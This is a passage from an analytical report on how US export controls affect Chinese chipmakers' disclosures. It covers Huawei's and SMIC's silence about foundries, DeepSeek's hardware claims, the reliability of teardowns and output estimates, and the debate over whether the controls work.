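By this reasoning, Huawei should guard the name of its memory supplier more closely than SMIC's, yet it names neither. This may be because some American rules depend on what a particular factory makes. ASML can still sell certain lithography machines to some SMIC sites, and a statement that one of those sites makes N+3 chips could end those sales.

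The argument also depends on firms still having foreign supplies to protect. SMIC did. CSIS cites a Reuters count of 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, that the Commerce Department approved for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. Industry sources told CSIS that the department denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants after August 2021. Huawei has less to lose because it has been cut off from TSMC since 2020, but some of its partners face fewer restrictions. CXMT, for example, isn't on the Entity List.

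Silence may not work for long, even if both premises are true. Harrell (2024) told a congressional commission that controls on individual Chinese firms had become harder to enforce because China is opaque and goods can be diverted within the country. The October 2022 rules instead applied to the whole country. Each firm had a reason to hide its suppliers, but their combined secrecy may have helped bring about these broader restrictions.

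### Reasons to display

Display could pay off with customers, investors, the Chinese state or Washington, and the evidence is different for each.

Demand for this year's Ascend chips already exceeds supply, so Huawei doesn't need publicity to sell them. But AI developers have to decide well in advance whether to adapt their software to Ascend, and a roadmap of faster chips gives them a reason to adapt it.

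Investors reward some Chinese firms when sanctions hit others. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that shares in Chinese suppliers of newly sanctioned firms gained 3.48 percent more than general market movements would predict, while American suppliers lost 2.93 percent. Investors apparently expected the sanctioned firms to buy more from Chinese suppliers. However, investors were reacting to a U.S. government decision, not to a firm's claims about its technology, and Huawei has no public shareholders to influence.

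The evidence on state support is mixed. 马新啸, 梁正一 and colleagues (*失之东隅，收之桑榆*, 2025) found that American export controls led local governments to increase digital subsidies and that the controls improved sanctioned firms' reputations. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* compared listed manufacturers before and after sanctions and found that research spending rose 16.58 percent relative to firm size or sales in the following year, partly because of subsidies. But Hayakawa and Yang (*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, 2025) found no such increase in matched data for 2015 to 2022. Firms report their own research spending, so an increase may partly reflect firms labelling more of their costs as research. None of these studies shows that firms received more money because they advertised their success.

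A firm's most ambitious goal in disclosing progress would be to persuade Washington to loosen its controls. USCBC, a council of American companies that do business in China, has already argued in its comments on the export rules that the controls help Chinese competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes calls to remove controls on advanced chips, partly to keep Chinese buyers dependent on American firms. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Trump had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 after concluding that Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. If that account is right, high performance totals for systems such as the CloudMatrix 384 helped change American policy.

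Trade diplomacy could also explain the change. *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls, thanks to open-source design* (Lim, 2025) describes how China's restrictions on rare-earth exports gave it leverage in trade talks that year. Displaying progress has also backfired before. In May 2020, the Commerce Department tightened the rules because Huawei was successfully replacing American chips with its own designs. CSIS quotes Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complaining that month that Huawei was undermining the restrictions "through an indigenization effort". In 2026, six months of publicity about Huawei's new chips did not prevent the November rule on remote access.

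### What the record fits

If these arguments are right, bias will depend on the kind of claim. Firms are likely to leave out where a chip came from and how hard it was to make, but give precise, flattering figures for what it can do.

| Kind of claim | Prediction | What the firms did |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry and process node | Silence | Huawei names neither; SMIC stopped reporting revenue by node in 2022 |
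| Memory supplier | Silence | Huawei gives its own brand names but no manufacturer |
| Yield | Silence | Neither firm gives a figure |
| Density and speed | Precise, flattering figures | Huawei gives density by footprint and compares phones two chip generations apart |
| Launch dates | Ambitious dates that may slip | Huawei launched the 950PR on time and moved the 960DT forward |
| Production volume | Unclear, because the arguments conflict | Huawei gives the number of SuperPoDs but no chip total |
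| Distance behind rivals | Silence | Executives have said that China lags |

Huawei's launch dates are the clearest problem for a simple version of the display argument. A firm that cared only about publicity would promise too much, because an ambitious date brings headlines immediately and any embarrassment comes later. Huawei, however, launched the 950PR in the quarter it had promised. The display argument can still hold if Huawei expects outsiders to check its dates and wants a reputation for keeping them. It may even have set cautious dates for the 960 so that it could announce an improvement. Its SuperPoDs did shrink, but that gets less attention than a missed launch.

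It is hard to predict how sanctions affect what Huawei reports about production volume. Publishing a high total would suggest that the controls had failed, but it would also help Washington estimate how many foreign dies and memory stacks Huawei still had. Publishing the number of SuperPoDs gives Huawei some of the publicity without revealing the total.

#### Ren Zhengfei's changing message

Huawei's founder and chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, has described the company's position differently to different audiences. At a February 2025 meeting, he told President Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his concerns about the lack of advanced domestic chips, according to CSIS. He said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that would make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.

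Four months later, Ren was much more modest in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Lim reports him saying that the United States was overstating Huawei's achievements. "Huawei is not that great," he said, and suggested that its chips were still a generation behind American ones. He added that stacking and packaging could make up for this.

Ren's modesty seems to contradict the display argument, but it could also have served Huawei's interests. The interview appeared during trade talks in London, when Huawei had good reason not to alarm American officials. He may also simply have been telling the truth. For AI chips, a lag of "a generation" was about right, because the Ascend 910C had roughly four-fifths of the H100's peak performance and Nvidia had since moved on to its Blackwell chips. For manufacturing, it understated the gap. SMIC's N+2 was about as dense as TSMC's N7,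 and TSMC was already mass-producing two later generations, N5 and N3.

By October 2026, Ren was openly triumphant. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) relays a *New York Times* interview in which Ren asked the reporters to thank Trump for pushing Huawei towards self-reliance. Huawei executives call a gilded hallway at its headquarters the "Trump Corridor". Ren predicted that China would eventually overtake the United States in chips. This was a show for Americans, and it left out how much the controls had hurt Huawei. CSIS reports that Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. Early in 2023, the company hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019.

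### From the Mate 60 Pro to tau scaling

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. It did not say who had made the processor or which manufacturing process they had used, and outsiders learned the process from TechInsights. State media drew the political conclusion that Huawei had not stated, and Huawei benefited from the story without disclosing these details. CSIS quotes an editorial claiming that "extreme suppression by the US has failed".

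SK Hynix had to investigate how Huawei had obtained its memory after it turned up in a Huawei phone.

In 2026, Huawei promoted the chip itself. He Tingbo announced tau scaling in May and published measurements from the new Kirin on 4 September, three days before the phone went on show. Huawei's press release compared the stacked chip to a two-storey apartment with lifts. Li and Ma report that the 2026 launch was the first of a new Kirin for a flagship phone in six years. Huawei had put several new Kirins in its phones in that time, so the claim makes sense only if it counts just the launches where Huawei promoted the chip.

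Huawei therefore became much more open about density and power, but not about who made the dies. This fits the joint prediction well, but there are other explanations for the change. By 2026, TechInsights had already identified both N+2 and N+3, so Huawei had little reason to stay quiet about the existence of advanced Chinese chips. It also had a new design to explain and more phones to sell. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) cites figures that put Huawei first in China's smartphone market in the second quarter of 2026, with a 22.6 percent share.

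### What sanctions add to ordinary marketing

Companies that face no sanctions also choose flattering figures. TSMC advertised a much larger density gain for N5 than measurements of its cells support. Nvidia has claimed a thousandfold increase in AI computing performance over eight years by comparing 16-bit arithmetic on an old chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a new one. Huawei's comparisons are no worse than these, so sanctions aren't needed to explain them.

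Chipmakers elsewhere also keep yields mostly secret, because customers could use them to negotiate lower prices. Intel made an exception in September 2024, when it needed to reassure potential customers, and said the defect density of its 18A process was below 0.40 per square centimetre. SMIC has published no such figure for N+3, but it has less need to win over foreign customers.

Firms also hide embarrassing suppliers for reasons unrelated to sanctions. In *Phantom of the Supply Chain*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that companies disclose suppliers with good environmental records and conceal those with poor ones.

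Huawei's silence about the foundry and process node of its chips is harder to explain as ordinary marketing. It advertised the Kirin 980 in 2018 as the first phone chip made on TSMC's 7 nm process and promoted the Kirin 9000 in 2020 as a 5 nm chip. It stopped naming the process after losing access to TSMC, while Qualcomm and MediaTek continued to name theirs.

Huawei's change of habit is the best evidence that sanctions have made firms more secretive about where their chips come from, though there is one innocent explanation. A company may not want to advertise a 7 nm phone chip in the same year that Apple launches a 3 nm one. Some companies do disclose older processes, and MediaTek names N6 as the process for its budget Helio G99. But the comparison is imperfect, because buyers expect less from a budget phone than from Huawei's flagship.

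### Research on sanctions and disclosure

The research is thin. There appears to be no published study of how often Chinese listed firms name their customers and suppliers before and after they join the Entity List. Such a study would need to compare listed firms with similar unlisted ones:

effect = change among listed firms − change among unlisted firms

If the share of firms naming their main customers fell from 40 to 20 percent among listed firms and from 40 to 35 percent among the others, the estimated effect of sanctions would be a fall of 15 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of the listed firms alone would give 20 points.

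Changes in Chinese rules would complicate the comparison. *Curbing Opportunism With Transparency* (2026) examines a 2021 regulation that required companies to name specific customers, though some firms kept theirs anonymous. The rule came into force shortly after SMIC was sanctioned, so researchers would have to separate its effect from that of sanctions. They would also need to know whether unsanctioned firms hid customers because they feared being sanctioned next.

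The closest large study measures political tension instead of sanctions. In *Does Foreign Investors' Information Access Vary with Geopolitical Tensions?*, Lu, Wu and Yang (2025) examined conference calls between companies and investors across 1,760 pairs of countries. According to Bennett's *Study* (2025), a university summary, the sample included more than 82,000 calls from 2002 to 2020. When tension between two countries rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change, investors from the other country asked almost 40 percent fewer questions. Managers' answers also became shorter and less detailed.

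The 40 percent figure measures a fall in questions, not in disclosure, and investors may have lost interest. Lu and colleagues' separate analysis is more relevant. It covers Chinese companies with one class of shares for domestic investors and another originally meant for foreigners. As tensions rose, these companies translated fewer of their filings into English and shortened the translations. They cut more when the Chinese text contained politically sensitive words, which, according to Bennett, included "Huawei" and "tariffs". This suggests the cuts were deliberate, although anyone who reads Chinese could still see the original filings.

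Sanctions may also affect firms' financial accounts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export control and earnings management*, found that American export controls increased earnings management, the use of accounting discretion to change reported profit, for example by recording revenue earlier or delaying a write-down. The effect was stronger at firms with weak oversight. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University's *Dr Suyi Liu Reveals Impact of Export Controls on Corporate Accounting Behaviour* (2025) calls this the first empirical evidence of the effect. The main channels included financial distress and unstable cash flow, so the firms seem to have been responding to money problems more than protecting secrets. Still, the finding is a reason not to accept a sanctioned firm's profit figures solely because an auditor has signed them.

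### The Chinese state's part

Chinese law sometimes requires firms to withhold information. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security but doesn't define them precisely. Chinese rules also allow, and in some cases require, firms to leave information out of their filings. An outsider who finds that Huawei or SMIC has left something out usually can't tell whether the firm feared American sanctions or Chinese prosecution.

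Russia provides a clearer example of sanctions changing what a company files. Kharon's *New Russian Rules Help Companies Conceal Disclosures* describes UOMZ, an optics manufacturer that had previously named its majority owner, a company under American sanctions. After a government decree allowed companies to withhold such details, UOMZ left out information about its shareholders, suppliers and markets. It cited the decree more than 20 times in one filing, so readers could at least see where information was missing.

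China's official media have spread Huawei's claims with little checking. Li and Ma, writing in the state-run *Global Times*, put the Kirin 9050 Pro's density gain at roughly 55 percent. Three weeks later, Chu reported a gain of 28 percent in the same newspaper, citing another state outlet. Huawei's own density figures give a gain of 54 percent, and Chu did not explain the difference. Chu also wrote that every phone in the Mate 90 series has a chip based on tau scaling, but one of them uses the Kirin 9030, a flat chip that Huawei was already selling in 2025, before it proposed the tau scaling law.

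Beijing has also increased the value of calling a chip "domestic". Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign ones. This gives sellers a strong reason to use the label broadly. It also gives AI developers a reason to publicise their use of Ascend chips, and less reason to mention any Nvidia chips they use. The government has put TechInsights, which can check such labels, on its unreliable entity list.

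### DeepSeek's account of its chips

DeepSeek has published unusually specific statements about its hardware. In its December 2024 paper on the V3 model, it reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, but it was never allowed to sell the more powerful H100 there.

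CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have had a motive to hide any H100s, because admitting to them would have meant confessing to a breach of American law. That motive isn't evidence that it had any. It does reduce the value of the statement, because DeepSeek would probably have named only H800s either way. Suppose the chance of this was 95 percent if it had used nothing else and 90 percent if it had also used H100s. The statement would then raise the odds that it used only H800s by a factor of just

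0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

The design of V3 is strong evidence that DeepSeek trained it on H800s. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noted that many of DeepSeek's improvements help most when the links between chips are slow, as they are on the H800 but not the H100. DeepSeek's engineers also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, which they would have had much less reason to do with H100s. This doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company.

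SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had at least 10,000 H100s, as well as 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Even if that estimate is correct, DeepSeek's statement about V3 could be true, because 10,000 H800s running continuously could have completed the reported training in about 12 days. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained its next model, R1, on H100s, which would contradict DeepSeek more directly. Nvidia said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, but Nvidia had an interest in denying that its chips had been smuggled.

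The cost figure misled more people than the choice of chip did. SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times DeepSeek's published training cost. The published figure covers a training run at rental prices and excludes earlier experiments and the purchase of the machines. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that the final run is a very poor guide to a project's actual cost.

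In September 2025, DeepSeek gave more detail in a version of its R1 paper published in *Nature*. It reported using 512 H800s for R1 and acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which it had used for preparatory work. Admitting this carried little risk because High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before Washington restricted their sale to China.

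## How far the independent evidence can be trusted

The people who check Huawei's claims have their own motives, and some of their methods can prove much more than others. Four tests help in judging an outside check, but very little evidence about Chinese chips passes all of them. A check is independent if the checker doesn't need the firm's samples, data, money or permission. It matches the claim if it measures what the firm claimed rather than something related. Its sampling is sound if the items examined represent the product as sold, and it is repeatable if someone else could do it again.

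| Evidence | Independence | Match | Sampling | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone teardown (Kirin 9030) | Pass | Pass for dimensions, fail for yield and cost | Partial: a few cuts | Pass |
| AI chip teardown (Ascend 910C) | Pass | Pass for who made the parts | Fail for 910Cs in general | Partial: full results only for subscribers |
| Benchmark (DeepSeek's 950DT tests) | Fail: Huawei helped | Depends on the speed each user gets | Partial: one model | Partial: few people can get both chips |
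| Output model (Epoch AI) | Partial: uses a Huawei sales plan | Fail: estimates supply, doesn't count chips | No sample | Pass for the arithmetic, not for the inputs |

The phone teardown is the most trustworthy evidence because anyone can buy the phone. Its weak point is sampling. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030, while TSMC's N6 offers both a dense type and a fast one. They suggest that SMIC gives designers less choice, perhaps because it has fewer customers and weaker design software. But they imaged logic only in the CPU cores. Their cut into the graphics processor landed on memory, so the chip may contain fast cells that they missed. They also took some of their evidence from others, including a photograph of the older Kirin 9020 and reviewers' speed tests.

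TechInsights' findings on the 910C have some outside support. The technology news site Dataconomy (2025) describes them as consistent with SemiAnalysis's earlier conclusion that Huawei relied on TSMC and Samsung. But this isn't quite a repeat of the teardown, and SemiAnalysis may have relied partly on TechInsights' own 2024 finding of a TSMC die in the 910B.

DeepSeek's tests of the 950DT are hard to repeat for legal reasons, even though the code is public. The United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell the B200 to China, and it has warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere could break its export rules. A laboratory comparing the two chips directly would have to consider these restrictions when choosing where to run the tests.

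Benchmark results also lose their test conditions as people repeat them. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers as concluding that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, then restates this as the H100 being 60 percent better, when it would be about 67 percent better. A single percentage is also a poor summary because the relative performance of two chips can depend heavily on how many users share them.

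Epoch AI has published its output model and inputs, so readers can rerun the calculation. This would reveal arithmetic mistakes but not errors in the inputs.

### What the checkers stand to gain

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis sell their analysis, so they choose how much to publish for free. *Huawei Pura 80 Teardown* says TechInsights identified a processor that Huawei never disclosed and that isn't the one the industry expected. The public page doesn't name the chip, so only subscribers can compare the finding with their own evidence.

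Ahmad and Wagner's report on the Kirin 9030 also advertises SemiAnalysis's new laboratory, and several times invites readers to commission a teardown. It criticises TechInsights as a company whose private-equity owners are trying to sell it and have deprived it of new equipment. These remarks about a competitor call for more caution than the measurements do. Ahmad and Wagner ask in the title whether SMIC's metal pitch is smaller than Intel's, then admit in the text that this is a "cherry picked metric". Still, competition between the two laboratories is useful, because each would gain from catching the other in a mistake.

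Nvidia's warnings to US politicians about Huawei's strength support its case for being allowed to sell more in China. An admission to customers that a Huawei product was better would be stronger evidence than these warnings, because it would make Nvidia's own chips harder to sell.

American officials have a reason to favor low estimates of Huawei's output, because these make export controls look successful. The figure Jeffrey Kessler gave at a hearing, 200,000 chips for 2025, was the lowest of the main estimates. But officials who want money for enforcement also have a reason to present China as a serious threat, and Kessler said at the same hearing that China was catching up quickly. We therefore can't infer from his interests whether he would have been tempted to lower the number or raise it.

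Chinese reviewers need Huawei's phones, preferably before their competitors get them, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the company. There is no clear public evidence of how Huawei treats critical reviewers. Geekerwan did publish scores that put the Kirin 9050 Pro well behind a 2023 Apple chip in single-core speed. A reviewer who depended heavily on Huawei's goodwill might have left that comparison out.

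### China's listing of TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list along with 13 other foreign organisations, many of them defence companies. According to *China sanctions foreign firms over actions harming national interests* (Gong, 2025), a report from the state broadcaster CGTN, the ministry accused the organisations of cooperating with Taiwan on military technology, making "egregious remarks" about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. The ministry called the listing lawful and necessary, and said that foreign organisations that obey the law had nothing to worry about.

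The ministry gave these grounds for the group as a whole, so it isn't certain which applied to TechInsights. Tom's Hardware notes that TechInsights is not a defence contractor and thinks its investigations of Huawei were probably the main reason it was included. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) also emphasises that the company exposed Huawei's reliance on foreign chips. The 910C findings had become public earlier that month.

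The date could also have been related to the wider trade dispute. World Trade Scanner's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates* (2025) notes that Washington had added a group of Chinese firms to its own Entity List the day before, and China tightened its controls on rare-earth exports on the same day as the listing.

According to CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), a summary from a Japanese centre for trade controls, the listed organisations may not trade with China or make new investments there. Nobody in China may do business or cooperate with them, explicitly including by sending them data or sensitive information. Earlier listings mostly restricted only trade and investment. The ban on cooperation matters most for teardowns, because a Chinese engineer who sends TechInsights a photograph of a die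 now risks breaking Chinese law. Global Trade Alert's *Inclusion of 22 foreign commercial entities to Unreliable Entity List* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, gives no date for the listing's removal.

TechInsights continued to examine phones after the listing. It published its first results from the Mate 80 Pro Max in December 2025. Its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro (SGT-AL50) Deep Dive Teardown* (2026) followed in March and used a phone from the Chinese market. The company doesn't say who bought the phone, but phones are easy to resell abroad.

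AI chips are probably a bigger problem. Huawei sells them to companies it can identify, and those companies would now break the law by passing one to TechInsights. By late November 2026, no public teardown had settled who made the memory in the Ascend 950. The listing is not clearly the cause, because the 950DT had only just entered service and TechInsights releases its most detailed work to subscribers first. Outsiders can still get access to some Ascend chips, and Shan and Patel tested a 950PR in 2026.

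### Estimates that share inputs

When two estimates agree, they seem to confirm each other. How much they really do depends on whether their errors have the same cause. Suppose each estimate has a typical error of σ, and ρ measures how closely the errors are related, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If two estimates are each typically off by 20 percent and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by 14 percent. If the correlation between the errors (ρ) is 0.8, the average is typically off by 19 percent, so the second estimate adds almost no accuracy.

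For example, Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 relies mostly on other people's figures.

| Main source of the input | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's reported sales plan for the 950PR | 750,000 | 50% |
| SemiAnalysis's figures for stockpiled memory and CXMT's wafers | 520,000 | 35% |
| Epoch AI's own smuggling scenario | 230,000 | 15% |

Epoch AI bases its estimate of chips with Chinese HBM on SemiAnalysis's figures, adding its own assumptions, such as Huawei's share of the memory. If CXMT starts only half as many HBM wafers as SemiAnalysis expects, Epoch AI's estimate also falls by about half. Similar memory forecasts from the two organisations are therefore not independent evidence.

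The estimate's match with the Wall Street Journal's figure has the same weakness, because both presumably rely on Huawei's plan for the 950PR. If Huawei sells 500,000 of these chips instead of 750,000, both totals will be 250,000 too high but will still match.

A figure from a different kind of evidence would be a better check on Epoch AI's estimate than the Wall Street Journal's matching total, even if it disagreed. Huawei's reported chip revenue, for example, looks low for 1.5 million chips. The revenue figure is too poorly sourced to refute the estimate, but it gives some reason to question the number of chips.

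Repetition can also mislead people about Huawei's strengths. The Cipher Brief cites CSIS for Ren Zhengfei's prediction about China's self-sufficiency in chips by 2028, so both publications rely on the same remark, which Ren made to Xi Jinping. The Cipher Brief does add an independent view from Martijn Rasser, a technology policy analyst, who considers the timeline "not credible" for the most advanced chips.

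### The argument that the controls work

McGuire thinks that advanced chips are the one large American advantage in AI, because China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else AI needs, including data, talent and electricity, and that the controls protect this advantage by keeping SMIC at 7 nm. He calculated in December 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. He writes that Huawei can't make up the difference in volume, because even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. He concludes that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls are working and a reason to keep them.

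The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that good controls delay China and raise its costs, giving the United States time to expand supply and deploy its own AI. By this more modest standard, the controls could be working even if Huawei improves every year.

There is strong evidence that Huawei's output is low. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. If the true output were twice as high, it would still be under 8 percent.

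The claim that the gap is widening should be treated with more caution. Epoch AI also expects a gap of about 17.5 times in peak performance per chip in 2027. Both organisations' figures appear to compare Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, with the Ascend 950. Epoch AI's numbers imply that Rubin has only about nine times the peak performance of the Ascend 960, which McGuire expected in the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since promised the 960DT for the first quarter of that year. If it delivers, the gap for much of 2027 will be about half as wide as McGuire predicted, though still wider than today's.

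Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei's total computing power to rise from roughly 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1 percent in 2028. McGuire expects the percentage to fall, but he counts all of Huawei's chips, including those with stockpiled foreign parts. The gap with Nvidia may therefore narrow for chips China can make by itself while widening for all the chips Huawei sells.

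One of McGuire's supporting points has not held up. He cited a Goldman Sachs projection that spending by China's large cloud companies would stay largely flat until 2027, and attributed their low spending to a lack of chips. In the first nine months of 2026, Tencent's capital expenditure rose 179 percent. Higher prices account for some of the increase in the industry's spending, but spending was clearly not flat.

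Low output at Huawei is also weaker evidence about Chinese AI than about Chinese factories. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and through companies in Southeast Asia. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) accepts that the controls slowed China but argues that China is narrowing the gap by using older chipmaking equipment, which it can still buy.

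### The argument that they backfire

Balbontin (2025) argues in *Backfire*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), that Washington's attempt to cripple Huawei made it more innovative. Huawei developed its own operating system and chips, and increased its share of the world telecoms equipment market. American suppliers lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Balbontin believes the United States can no longer destroy a company like Huawei and hurts its own firms by trying.

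Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument in Taipei in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors the energy and government support to develop faster. Tech Policy Press adds that the controls convinced Chinese companies they had to become self-sufficient, so they began designing products for domestic chips. *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Huawei's chairman thanked the American government for enabling China's chip industry to grow.

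American companies have certainly lost sales. Asia Society cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs for the American firms whose technology the controls are meant to protect. The exact loss is harder to establish, because Balbontin's figure of $33 billion depends on an estimate of what Huawei would otherwise have bought.

It's less clear that the lost sales made Huawei stronger. Some of Balbontin's most impressive evidence comes from Huawei itself, including its claims to have replaced more than 13,000 components and to have built an ecosystem independent of American technology. The second claim can't cover the factories that make its chips, since SMIC used American machines to make Huawei's 2023 phone chip. Balbontin is also inconsistent about Huawei's share of the telecoms equipment market in 2024, which is 34 percent in the summary and 31 percent in the introduction.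 The share rises by two points from 2018 in both versions, but that is a small change, and telecoms equipment sales are little evidence of progress in AI chips. Huawei's phone sales, by contrast, collapsed after the controls.

Some evidence of innovation comes from outside Huawei. Downing relays a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm, an American competitor, will license the patents behind LogicFolding. A company can license patents to avoid a lawsuit without planning to use them, but it rarely pays for ones it considers worthless.

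A larger domestic market share can also be misleading. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. Suppose Chinese companies sell 1 million chips and foreign companies sell 3 million. If controls cut foreign sales to 1 million, the Chinese share doubles from 25 to 50 percent even though Chinese sales haven't grown. For the same reason, Huang's figures are better evidence that Nvidia lost business than that its rivals improved.

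### What would have happened without controls

Both arguments depend on a comparison with a world that nobody can observe:

effect of controls = Huawei's actual output − its output without controls

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. If Huawei would have produced 3 million with free access to TSMC and Korean memory, the controls cut its output by about 70 percent. If Chinese companies would have kept buying Nvidia chips without the controls, and Huawei would have produced only 400,000, the controls more than doubled its output. A teardown or better production data can improve the 880,000 estimate, but not the estimate of what Huawei would have produced without the controls.

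Ahmad and Wagner try to gauge the effect of export controls by comparing SMIC's N+3 with TSMC's N6, since SMIC faces heavy controls and TSMC can buy the West's best equipment. The comparison shows how SMIC had to work around its lack of EUV machines, but it can't isolate the controls' effect because TSMC also has more experience and many more customers. Samsung and Intel have struggled to keep up with TSMC even though both can buy EUV machines.

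Huawei's history is a better guide. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first to use its N5 process. Without the 2020 rules, Huawei would very probably still be using TSMC's newest processes, and its chips would be better than they are now. But SMIC would have lacked its most important customer for advanced chips and much of the practice that led to its N+3 process. The controls may well have weakened Huawei's products while strengthening China's chip factories.

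It's also hard to know how much of China's effort the controls caused. Balbontin writes that Huawei began preparing for American restrictions as early as 2012, seven years before the United States added it to the Entity List. The Cipher Brief describes China's pursuit of self-sufficiency as decades old. CSIS reports that Chinese capacity for older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, although the main controls target advanced chips. But fear of future controls is one reason Chinese companies now buy these older chips at home, so this growth doesn't reliably show what would have happened without controls.

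Other industries show that open trade can also create strong competitors. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* discusses solar panels and electric cars, where China rose without facing comparable restrictions. Tesla helped build a Chinese supply chain that now serves its rivals, and many of its early Chinese employees reportedly went to work for them. CSIS does not claim that controls would have prevented this. The comparison with chips is also limited, because no single foreign company controlled a machine as essential to electric cars as ASML's EUV machines are to the most advanced chips.

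Large sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would provide a partial test. If Huang is right, Chinese companies would order fewer Ascend chips, and Huawei would have less money and customer feedback to improve them. McGuire's argument implies that companies would buy H200s on top of every Ascend they could get, because domestic supply is so far below demand. Huawei's orders from private buyers would show which happened. Orders from state-funded data centres would reveal little, since Beijing has told them to use only Chinese AI chips.
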